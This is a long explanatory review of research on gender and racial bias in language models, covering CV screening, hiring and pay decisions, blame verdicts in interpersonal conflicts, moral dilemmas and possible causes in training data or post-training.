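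One possible reason is that whole-number ratings are coarse. Two well-matched CVs may both get an 8, but a model that has to choose one must break the tie, and a candidate's name or position in the list can be enough to decide it. Another possible reason is that seeing a man and a woman side by side makes gender more noticeable. Rozado's results do not show which explanation is right.

In either case, the 56.9 per cent measures how often the models chose the woman, not how much better they rate women. A strong lean in a few close cases could give the same average as a weak lean in every case. Suppose the content of the CVs settles 80 of every 100 choices. Because the names are swapped, the model picks the woman in 40 of those. If it also picks her in 17 of the 20 close cases, her total reaches 57.

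Allowing ties can make such a gap disappear. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with ethnicity instead of gender. Nine open models compared CVs that were identical except for a section on interests and community work, which hinted at the candidate's background. When the models had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the first CV. One comparison gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, meaning one group's rate was only 39 per cent of the other's, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94 per cent of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

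Rozado's models had to name one winner, so being forced to choose may explain some of the lead for women. But *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) let nine models abstain when two candidates were equally qualified, and they did not do so reliably. For software engineering jobs, some favoured women and Black candidates. The equal CVs in this study were reworded copies of each other, so the models may have found differences in wording that Chen and Xiao's near-identical CVs did not have.

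The size of the gap also depends on what the candidates are chosen for. For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), Rozado had 20 models make 12 kinds of choice that help the person chosen, such as promotions and mortgages, and 12 that harm them, such as layoffs and evictions. The models chose the woman in 56.4 per cent of the helpful choices and 48.7 per cent of the harmful ones. They picked clearly more men in only one kind of harmful choice, verdicts on relationship conflicts, so a general tendency to benefit women doesn't explain the results well. Nor does a tendency to name the woman whatever the choice, which would have led the models to pick more women for harm too.

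### Scores for single CVs

Other studies have found clearer gaps in single ratings. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) took 60 real, anonymised American CVs and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to convert them into the standard Japanese format. Each CV appeared under 12 men's and 12 women's first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare.

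Women scored 0.162 points higher on average, equivalent to giving one woman in six an extra point. The effect size was d = 0.219, more than twice Rozado's 0.09. This d is the gap relative to how much the score difference between the two versions of a CV varied. The gap was only about a tenth of the standard deviation of each model's scores overall.

| Model | Women's lead (d) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.383 |
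| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.343 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.310 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.153 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072, not significant |

Women also scored higher for their fit with Japanese workplace culture, although they hold only about 11 per cent of management posts in Japan. Hoffstedde and colleagues suggest that the models applied a general preference for diversity rather than knowledge of Japanese companies.

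Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender reduced the average gap only to 0.137, a change that could be due to chance. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap, which was inevitable because the two versions of each CV were then identical. GPT-4o refused 42 per cent of the requests with masked names, so Hoffstedde and colleagues left it out of this comparison.

#### Gender and race together

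An average lead for women can hide large differences among men. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score, from 0 to 100, about 361,000 invented CVs for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each candidate's experience, education and skills at random and added a name that suggested both gender and race. With so many CVs, every group should be equally qualified on average.

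| Group | Score compared with white men |
|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 |
| White women | +0.223 |
| Black men | −0.303 |

Women scored 0.452 points higher than men overall. The gap was 0.223 points among white candidates but 0.682 among Black candidates, because GPT-3.5 gave Black women the highest scores and Black men the lowest. A test that used only white-sounding names would have missed most of the gap and the fact that Black men scored lowest.

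These small differences in average score can affect whether a CV passes a cut-off, because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. An average loss of 0.3 points out of 100 can mean that about six CVs in a hundred lost five points each. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35 per cent of candidates reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely.

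The researchers later tested four more models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Their VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower than white men.

Two other studies found gender bias in the same direction. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and candidates who were not white.

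### Job adverts without CVs

*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) is the largest study with contrary results, but it used job adverts without CVs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi collected 332,044 adverts from an Indian government job portal. For each advert, they asked six open models which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview. They conclude that most of the models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs.

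Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's figures support the claim about pay better than the claim about most models. The first column below gives women's share of the choices in the main test, the second gives their share when the researchers reversed the order of "Mr." and "Ms.", and the third gives the average of the two.

| Model | Main test | Order reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
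| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

Even in the main test, three of the six models chose women more often than men. Ministral almost always chose the first option, which made it seem to reject nearly every woman. With the order of the CVs balanced, only Qwen and Llama 3.1 favoured men.

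To compare pay fairly, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted how probable "Ms." had to be to count as a choice, so that each model chose women for half of the adverts. In five of the six models, the jobs that went to women offered lower pay than those that went to men. The gap was about 9 per cent for Granite and Llama 3.1, 13 per cent for Qwen, 48 per cent for Gemma and 57 per cent for Ministral. For Llama 3, the jobs that went to women offered about 16 per cent more. These figures cover only the 36 per cent of adverts that stated a salary.

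For Llama 3.1, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also compared adverts for the same occupation with similar requirements, and the pay gap disappeared. The overall gap arose because the model chose women more often in lower-paid occupations. Within an occupation, it was more likely to choose women for full-time jobs than for internships and part-time work, which paid less.

The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes another contrary result, from a study of three models that ranked CVs. Across 550 real CVs, the models favoured women's names only 11 per cent of the time, HR Dive reports. They never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with white men. Rozado notes that the study tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar they are. The result may not hold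 for a chatbot that reads two CVs and answers a question about them.

### Six occupations in Mexico

*Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026) tested whether the gap depended on the job. The researchers generated CVs with common Mexican names, employers and schools, and used about 2,350 for each of six occupations. GPT-4o scored the CVs from 1 to 10 in groups of ten. The researchers then swapped the first name and stated gender on every CV, shuffled the groups and had GPT-4o score them again.

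The table shows how much higher the woman's version of a CV scored than the man's. A minus sign means the man's version scored higher.

| Occupation | CVs that began as women's | CVs that began as men's | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school teacher | 0.298 | 0.245 | 0.27 |
| Nurse | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.25 |
| Cleaning supervisor | 0.171 | 0.117 | 0.14 |
| Chief financial officer | 0.106 | 0.073 | 0.09 |
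| Software developer | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.08 |
| Truck driver | −0.151 | 0.066 | −0.04 |

Women led in five of the six occupations, including two dominated by men. Cruz and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-4o penalised women in software development, but their results show the opposite.

The result for truck drivers is uncertain because both sets of CVs scored higher the second time, whichever way the gender had changed. GPT-4o probably marked the second round more generously. Averaging the two sets cancels this effect and leaves men ahead by 0.04 points, a gap that could be due to chance, judging by the published confidence intervals. The study therefore shows clearly that the size of women's lead depends on the occupation, but gives only weak evidence that men lead in some occupations.

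Small average gaps can have a larger effect on a shortlist. In the first round, women made up half of the candidates but about 75 per cent of the top 2 per cent of nurses and 60 per cent of the top 2 per cent of financial officers. These groups contain fewer than 50 CVs each, so the shares are approximate.

### Hired more often, offered less

A model can also favour women in one decision and men in the next. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 real, anonymised CVs and asked them, in separate questions, to rate how qualified the candidate was, decide whether to hire them, and name a salary for a candidate they were hiring. A man's or woman's first name, or pronouns after a gender-neutral name, indicated the candidate's gender.

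The models generally rated women as more qualified and were 14 per cent more likely to hire them. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The widest gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries combined, the gap was less than three cents.

The lower offers cannot explain the higher hiring rate, because the models answered each question without seeing their answers to the others. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a question seems likely to expose bias. A question about salary may trigger this less than one about hiring, but they did not test that.

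These results favour female applicants as a group, because a 14 per cent better chance of a job outweighs a pay gap of three cents in the dollar, but the gap disadvantages a woman who gets the job. The study is based on a 2024 thesis and covers older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. It still shows that testing hiring decisions alone can miss a bias in pay.

### Why the results disagree

Model size explains little of the difference in bias between models. Rozado found no sign that larger models were less biased. The six models in the Indian study were all small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but women's average share of the choices ranged from 18 to 93 per cent. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are the same size and from the same company, but one strongly favoured women and the other leaned towards men.

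The age of a model may matter, but it cannot be the whole explanation either, because two studies of GPT-3.5 Turbo had opposite results. An and colleagues asked the model for a score out of 100 and found that it favoured women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which compared thirteen models, asked for a yes or no and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men.

Differences in the task and the prompt are a more convincing explanation. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's models were given only a job advert and two candidates' titles. The candidates differed only in gender, so the models could do little but match gender to the job. A CV gives a model other information to use. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also showed that changing the prompt can greatly change the results. When they told Llama 3.1 to answer as a disagreeable person, women's share of the choices fell from 41 to 11 per cent.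 When they told it to answer as someone very open to new experience, the share rose to 95 per cent.

Instructions to be fair have had much weaker effects. The instruction in the Japanese study made no significant difference. Gerszberg and colleagues' appeal to diversity, equity and inclusion did not reduce bias consistently. Cruz and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge only merit, which reduced the gaps in some occupations but did not remove them.

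There is little evidence that the country in which a test is set determines whether models favour women or men. They favoured women in the tests set in Japan, in most occupations in the Mexican test and in most of the American tests. The Indian study used different models and a different task as well as a different setting, so its results cannot be attributed to India. Location may affect the size of the gap. An and colleagues found that women led by more among candidates from California and New York than among those from Florida, Georgia and Texas, but five states are too few to show why.

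Occupation affects the size of the gap more clearly. In the Indian study, Llama 3.1 chose women for 31 per cent of construction jobs and 50 per cent of personal care jobs. Recent models still associate some jobs strongly with one sex. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) had models invent names for doctors in India. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave women's names to 0.13 per cent of orthopaedic surgeons and 99.36 per cent of obstetricians and gynaecologists.

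These associations do not necessarily determine who gets a job. Women led men in all 70 of Rozado's professions, including those that employ mostly men. In the Japanese study, their lead was about the same for doctors (d = 0.220) as for finance managers (0.207), and slightly smaller for nurses (0.171). Occupational stereotypes seem to matter most when a model is given little other information about the candidates. A proper test would give the same models the same jobs with and without CVs, but no study here did so.

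### What these tests cannot show about real hiring

Most of these tests use equally qualified candidates by design. Real applicants usually differ, and a clear difference in ability may leave little room for gender to affect the choice. When one of Castleman and colleagues' candidates was plainly better qualified, Claude Sonnet 4 chose that candidate 96 per cent of the time. A tendency to favour women would matter most when candidates are closely matched, as Rozado points out they often are once an employer has narrowed the field to a few finalists.

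The CVs are also simpler than real ones. Rozado used only CVs written by language models, and An and colleagues assembled theirs from lists of jobs and skills. Women and men may describe the same work differently, and a model may rate one style higher than the other. A name swap cannot detect this, because it keeps the wording the same for both sexes.

For the same reason, removing names may work less well in practice than in the Japanese study, where the name was the only sign of gender. A real CV might also mention a women's football team or maternity leave. Chen and Xiao's models identified a candidate's ethnic background in 76 per cent of cases from interests and community work alone. But this ability had very little effect on the scores they gave. Candidates from minority groups scored within 0.13 points of Anglo candidates on a 100-point scale.

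Testing a model also doesn't show whom an employer using it would hire. *Mapping the use of large language models in hiring decisions*, a 2026 review, describes hiring as a mixture of technology, formal procedures, human judgement and an organisation's habits. A recruiter may overrule a model's ranking or never look below the top ten names. VoxDev's article estimates that the biases could affect about 820,000 white women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the United States, but the estimate assumes that employers screen entry-level applicants by the model's score alone.

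Whether using a model helps women depends on what it replaces, so even a reliable measure of the model's bias would not be enough to tell. A model that slightly favours women could make outcomes more equal at a company whose recruiters favour men, but less equal at one whose recruiters already favour women. Finding out would require recruiters and models to judge the same applications.

Commercial hiring software may behave differently from a general chatbot with a short prompt. Most of the largest American companies use screening software from Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers. In most of these CV tests the models favoured women, the opposite of the alleged bias, but the tests did not examine Workday's software and so cannot show whether the claims are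 true.

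## Judging blame and harm when gender is swapped

When a model judges a quarrel, the gender of either person can affect its verdict. If it blames men more than women for the same conduct, it may be judging men more strictly or favouring the women they upset. Only a test that changes one person's gender at a time can separate these explanations. Sharma and colleagues published such a test in October 2026 and found that the gender of the person affected mattered more than the gender of the person being judged.

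### One quarrel in four versions

The 11,270 conflicts came from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the narrator was at fault. Sharma and colleagues kept posts that involved one opponent, stated both genders and had at least 70 per cent agreement among readers. GPT-5 mini, Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and a 32B DeepSeek model judged every post in all four combinations of narrator and opponent gender. A verdict against the narrator could mean that the narrator alone was at fault or that both people were.

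In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted the degree would justify the extra rent and debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, and three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Llama called his financial concerns reasonable in the boyfriend version but faulted him for putting them ahead of his girlfriend's education in the other. GPT-5 mini blamed both partners in the girlfriend version.

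Swapping one person's gender changed between 5 per cent (Llama) and 19 per cent (Qwen) of the verdicts. Between 64 and 73 per cent of the changed verdicts favoured women. A changed verdict counted as favouring women if the model cleared the narrator when the narrator became a woman, or blamed the narrator when the other person became a woman.

Some of these changes were random, so the table also shows a net effect, which is the number of changes that favoured women minus the number that favoured men, per 100 comparisons.

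| Model | Narrator's gender changed: share favouring women | Net effect | Other person's gender changed: share favouring women | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 57% | 0.9 | 70% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58% | 1.6 | 84% | 8.1 |
| Llama-70B | 62% | 1.0 | 82% | 3.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 53% | 1.1 | 73% | 9.4 |

The models were slightly more lenient towards female narrators, and considerably harsher towards narrators of either sex in conflict with a woman. In a regression that estimated both effects together, female narrators had 9 to 52 per cent lower odds of blame, depending on the model. Having a female opponent multiplied the narrator's odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2.

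### What 9.2 times the odds means

GPT-5 mini blamed 14 per cent of male narrators whose opponent was a man and 23 per cent of those whose opponent was a woman. Its odds multiplier for a female opponent was 9.2, the highest of the four. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 14 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.14/0.86, or 0.16. Multiplying those odds by 9.2 gives 1.5, a probability of 60 per cent, which is far higher than the observed 23 per cent.

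The calculation fails because the multiplier applies to individual posts, not to the average rate. The regression gives each post its own starting probability of blame, and the multiplier's effect depends on that probability.

| Probability of blame with a male opponent | With a female opponent |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

Most posts are near one end of this range, where even a ninefold increase in the odds changes few verdicts. The effect is large only when the model could plausibly have decided either way. Across all the posts, GPT-5 mini blamed about nine more of every hundred male narrators when the opponent was a woman. The odds calculated from the two average rates rose by a factor of only 1.8.

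The multipliers also don't reliably show which model has the largest bias. Qwen had the lowest multiplier, 2.7, but its rate of blame for male narrators rose from 20 to 30 per cent. Llama's multiplier was 8.1, and its rate rose only from 7 to 11 per cent.

### Romance, culture and sympathy

Sharma and colleagues repeated the regression on the 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romance, where swapping gender could not turn a mixed couple into a same-sex one. A female opponent still raised the odds that the narrator was blamed in all four models, by factors of 2.1 to 4.2. Leniency towards female narrators remained significant in three models and narrowly missed significance in Qwen. Romance therefore cannot explain the whole effect, but it seems to strengthen it. Romantic partners featured in 51 to 60 per cent of the posts where a female opponent led a model to blame the narrator, compared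 with 30 to 35 per cent of the posts where no verdict changed.

In all four models, the effect of a female opponent was stronger in conflicts about relationships or communication and weaker in family conflicts. In GPT-5 mini and Qwen, the effect was also large in quarrels about marriage and housework.

In a second check, the models judged 766 of the posts after being told to answer as a person, a man or a woman from one of 19 cultures. For GPT-5 mini, Llama and Qwen, a female opponent significantly raised the odds that the narrator was blamed in all 57 combinations. DeepSeek blamed too few narrators for a useful comparison. Krys and colleagues had found a smaller preference for women among students in more equal societies, but the models showed no clear pattern of this kind. This may be weak evidence about the cultures, since a model told to answer as a Norwegian may not judge as Norwegians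 do.

For 15 per cent of the posts, Sharma and colleagues also had the models rate the opponent from 1 to 10 on seven qualities. The table shows how the average rating changed when the opponent became a woman.

| Quality | Change, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| Sympathy for the person | +0.42 to +0.50 |
| Harm suffered | +0.29 to +0.47 |
| Reasonableness | +0.29 to +0.49 |
| Vulnerability | +0.30 to +0.61 |
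| Need for protection | +0.31 to +0.52 |
| Control over the situation | −0.22 to −0.15 |
| Responsibility for the conflict | −0.55 to −0.34 |

The shifts were small but went in the same direction in every model. In three of the four models, larger increases in the sympathy, harm and reasonableness ratings were associated with new blame for the narrator. But the ratings also rose in posts where the verdict stayed the same, and the models gave them in answer to a separate question. The ratings may therefore reflect the same bias as the verdicts without causing it, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim a causal link.

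They also acknowledge that the forum is in English and largely Western, and that they chose posts on which its readers mostly agreed. They did not include non-binary people or test whether race, class or age changes the effect.

### Tests that change both genders at once

Most other studies of conflicts swap the man and the woman, which changes both genders at once and makes the results hard to interpret. GPT-5 mini, for example, blamed 23 per cent of men in conflict with a woman but only 13 per cent of women in conflict with a man. It blamed 14 per cent of men in conflict with another man, so nine of the ten points came from the opponent's gender rather than from leniency towards women who do wrong.

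Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) wrote 29 short disputes between spouses for *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, such as one about whether to send the children to a private or a public school, and asked 13 models who was right. Only the names indicated gender. Each pair of names appeared in both orders with the wording otherwise unchanged, so neither the order nor the spouses' positions could favour one sex.

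They scored an answer as −1 if the model chose the first-named spouse and +1 if it chose the second. Their bias score, B, is the average when the woman came second minus the average when she came first. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of disputes in which the model sided with the woman when she came first and second, then

B = (2p₂ − 1) − (1 − 2p₁) = 2(p₁ + p₂) − 2

and the average share of verdicts for the woman is ½ + B/4. It was 55 per cent for the least biased model, a version of Llama 2, and 82 per cent for text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model. GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model in the study, sided with the woman about 60 per cent of the time. People with gender-neutral names did better than men and worse than women.

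Because each model had to choose a winner, the test cannot separate leniency towards the wife from harshness towards the husband. As with the CVs, a forced choice can also turn a slight preference into a large gap in the results.

In 16 of the disputes, the first spouse took the position of a traditional husband, for example by insisting that the other stay at home with the children. The models tended to side with the second spouse, even when that spouse had a man's name. Levy and colleagues take this as a rejection of traditional male dominance. But in one dispute the first spouse came home drunk and wanted sex when the other did not, so the conduct alone may explain why the models sided with the second spouse.

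In *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements*, Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024) changed the main character's gender in 908 short stories without changing the plot. They sometimes changed a supporting character's gender as well to preserve the meaning. Ten models gave a different moral judgement in 6 to 24 per cent of the pairs, and 63 to 88 per cent of these differences favoured the woman. Changing the gender would probably alter fewer judgements in ordinary stories, because Bajaj and colleagues used an OpenAI model to find stories that were likely to reveal bias. If that model favoured women, the selection could also have exaggerated how much the other models favoured them.

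*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included both kinds of swap. The researchers wrote 1,298 accounts in which the narrator admits to bad behaviour and asks for an opinion. The behaviour, its severity and the style were the same for male and female narrators. In conflicts between partners, the partner was always the opposite gender to the narrator. In public conflicts, the other person had no stated gender.

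Across ten recent models, answers fully blamed men more often than women, by about 23 percentage points in conflicts between partners and 6 points in public conflicts. GPT-5.4's rates of full blame in conflicts between partners were 90 per cent for men and 68 per cent for women. The gap was larger where both genders changed, as Sharma and colleagues' results would predict. However, the two sets also described different kinds of conflict, and quarrels between partners may attract more gendered judgements for other reasons. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models tested, also scored the answers, so its own bias could have affected the scores.

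### Debates that the model writes itself

Models can also favour women in disagreements where nobody has done anything wrong. Arif, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *With a Grain of SALT*, had four small Llama and Gemma models write debates between "a male and a female" on 25 topics with no clear right answer, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each debate was then given a winner. The bias score, which was the man's wins minus his losses, divided by the number of debates, ranged from −0.56 to −0.68. If there were no ties, the woman won 78 to 84 per cent of the debates.

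The topic was the same for both sexes, and each debate appeared both with the man named first and with the woman named first. But the model wrote the arguments and assigned them to the speakers. The woman may have won because the model gave her the stronger arguments. If so, the verdict was fair and the bias was in the arguments.

A test by Arif and colleagues supports this possibility. It used debate topics with an accepted moral answer, such as whether to protect animals from cruelty, and recorded which speaker the models assigned to the wrong side. They assigned it to the man in 62 to 96 per cent of cases (scores of −0.24 to −0.92). Models that favoured women in debates did not necessarily do more for them in practical tasks. When DeepSeek-R1 compared anonymised career advice that the smallest Gemma model had written for men and women, it chose the advice for men clearly more often (a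 score of +0.44).

### Violence to prevent a catastrophe

The largest differences come from dilemmas about harming someone for a greater good. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate from 1 to 7 how much it agreed that various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Only the act or the victim changed between questions. GPT-4 gave harassing a woman the lowest score, 1, in all 50 attempts, compared with averages of 3.34 for harassing a man and 3.61 for sacrificing a person's life.

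Abuse produced a similar gap, averaging 1 for a woman and 4.2 for a man, but torture did not (4.25 and 4.74). Fulgu and Capraro argue that a general tendency to protect women would have affected answers about both acts, and that GPT-4 was instead sensitive to forms of violence central to debates about gender equality. The gap may also reflect a difference in the acts imagined, since "abuse a woman" could suggest domestic or sexual violence more readily than "abuse a man".

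Their last experiment avoided this problem by describing the act. A bomb disposal expert called Andrew or Amanda could obtain a disarming code only by kidnapping and hurting an innocent person called Adam or Anna. GPT-4 answered 20 times for each combination. The table shows how strongly it agreed, on average, that the violence was acceptable. Two of the figures were calculated from the published differences.

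| Person using violence | Against Adam | Against Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| Amanda | 6.40 | 3.10 |

The expert's gender and the victim's gender both affected GPT-4's answers, and the victim's gender mattered more when the expert was a woman. But the 20 answers show only how GPT-4 responds to this one question, and a different story might have produced a different pattern.

GPT-4 showed no such bias when Fulgu and Capraro asked it to rank the acts by how wrong they were. In 18 of 20 attempts it ranked sacrificing a person as the most wrong, followed by torture, abuse and harassment, and it did not distinguish between male and female victims. Asking a model directly for its principles can therefore miss a bias in how it applies them.

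In a March 2026 interview with PsyPost (Dolan, *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases*), Capraro cautioned that the results might not describe current models. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, then put the questions about abuse and torture to ten newer models, with 50 attempts per question. Seven judged at least one act significantly more acceptable when the victim was a man, and no model showed a significant gap in the other direction.

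| Model | Abuse, woman / man | Torture, woman / man |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 / 7.00 | 5.08 / 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 / 7.00 | 7.00 / 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 / 6.10 | 1.22 / 5.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 / 7.00 | 6.74 / 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 / 7.00 | 6.94 / 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 / 4.78 | 4.84 / 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 / 5.06 | 5.00 / 5.10 |

The other three models each gave the same answer every time. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot strongly disagreed with all four acts, and DeepSeek V4-Flash strongly agreed with all of them. A gender gap cannot appear when a model's answers are all at the same end of the scale, so these models could still treat women and men differently in a less extreme dilemma. The same applies to Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about torture.

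Refusals followed a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman, and Gemini declined five of these and three about torturing a woman. Neither model refused a question about a man.

People show a milder form of this preference. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments in which participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. The models may have learned the preference from human writing, but their answers alone cannot show where it came from.

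### Whether such verdicts help women

A woman may benefit if a chatbot tells her partner that he was wrong, but this protection can also imply that she is weak. If the model's judgment rests on an assumption that women are more vulnerable and less in control, it resembles benevolent sexism, and the same assumption could count against her when she wants authority instead of sympathy.

Sharma and colleagues' ratings give this objection some support, since all four models rated female opponents as more in need of protection and less in control. But the difference in control ratings was at most 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, and vulnerability and need for protection were less consistently linked to changed verdicts than sympathy, harm and reasonableness. A model that rates a woman's behaviour as more reasonable is not treating her as weak, so benevolent sexism is probably only part of the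 explanation.

Unequal blame also wrongs men. Models are more likely to blame a man than a woman for the same conduct, and less likely to take his side when someone else has treated him badly. For Llama, the second problem may be more serious. Llama rarely blamed anyone, but in some posts it cleared the narrator when the opponent was a man and blamed the narrator when the opponent was a woman. The forum's readers had blamed the narrator in 44 per cent of these posts, compared with 17 per cent of the posts where Llama's verdict never changed. Where the readers blamed the narrator, Llama's harsher verdict matched theirs, and its mistake may have been to excuse bad treatment of a man. However, the readers knew the original genders and may have had the same bias.

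One could defend some difference in treatment by arguing that gender is sometimes relevant. A man who shouts at a woman may frighten her more than she would frighten him by shouting, because men are usually stronger. That could justify different verdicts on threats and violence, but it hardly applies to a disagreement about rent and a degree.

The bias against people in conflict with women also affects other women. All four models blamed women in conflict with a woman more often than men in conflict with a man.

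| Model | Man in conflict with a man | Woman in conflict with a woman |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 21% |
| Llama-70B | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen-32B | 20% | 29% |

Sharma and colleagues count harsher blame in these cases as favouring women, because it favours the woman on the other side. But it disadvantages the woman who asked for the verdict, who is more likely to be told she was wrong in a quarrel with a female colleague than a man is in the same quarrel with a male colleague.

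## Comparing model generations and training stages

Most of the recent tests of hiring and blame found an advantage for women, and researchers offer two main explanations, which could both be true. One is that the training text already describes women more warmly than men. The other is that post-training overcorrects, because developers use it partly to remove bias against women. If the training text is responsible, a base model, which has had no post-training, should already favour women. If post-training is responsible, the preference should appear or grow during that stage.

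### Thirteen models on one hiring task

Gao and colleagues compared thirteen models in June 2026. They took 6,007 real American adverts for entry-level jobs and created pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a man's name and the other a woman's. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to offering them a phone interview, judging 48,048 pairs in total. A similar test compared names common among Black and white Americans.

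The table shows how many percentage points higher each model's rate of "yes" answers was for women than for men, and for Black candidates than for white ones. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Model | Women's lead | Black candidates' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.80* | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.12* | 1.04* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.85* | 0.61* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84* | 3.01* |
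| GPT-oss-120b | 0.68* | 0.16 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.67* | 1.60* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.63* | 1.04* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53* | 0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.41* | 0.70* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18* | 0.67* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 0.37* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.11 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −1.92* | −2.12* |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that significantly favoured men. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, and two showed no gap. Most of the gaps were under one percentage point, but Claude 3 Haiku's was large relative to its acceptance rate. It accepted only a quarter of candidates, and it accepted women about 26 per cent more often than men.

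Gao and colleagues report that the gender and race gaps are positively correlated across models, which they interpret as a sign of a common cause in post-training. They do not give a coefficient, but the value calculated from the table is 0.31, which could easily be chance with thirteen models. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo it is −0.07, so the positive correlation depends entirely on that model. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest lead for women but no significant race gap, and Llama 3.1 8B had the largest lead for Black candidates but only a modest one for women.

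Even a strong correlation would not show that post-training was the cause. Models from different years also differ in their training text, size and design, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had also been post-trained. It favoured women in An and colleagues' test, and in this one it accepted 91 per cent of candidates, so it was hardly selecting among them.

### Positive words and female words

Evidence for the training-text explanation comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They are learned from text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020) examined seven widely used sets of embeddings, trained on sources such as Google News, Wikipedia, Twitter and web pages.

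Rozado constructed a line from masculine to feminine by combining the embeddings of words such as "woman" and "female" and subtracting those of words such as "man" and "male". Rozado then placed 3,623 words that people had labelled positive or negative on this line. In most of the embeddings, positive words tended to lie nearer the feminine end and negative words nearer the masculine end, but the embeddings trained on Twitter showed no overall lean. The pattern was mild but held across most of 16 other word lists. A list of 50 words that earlier studies had often used showed no difference.

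This is consistent with the better-known finding that embeddings link men with prestigious jobs. "Engineer" and "programmer" lie nearer the masculine end, as do "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer".

The pattern nearly disappeared when Rozado built the line from men's and women's first names, with five of the seven sets close to neutral. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) also found no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names, although men's names were closer to words about work and women's to words about family. Most CV tests indicate gender only through names, so these sentiment associations are a weak explanation for their results. But a modern model can infer from a name that a candidate is a woman and then draw on what it has learned about women in general.

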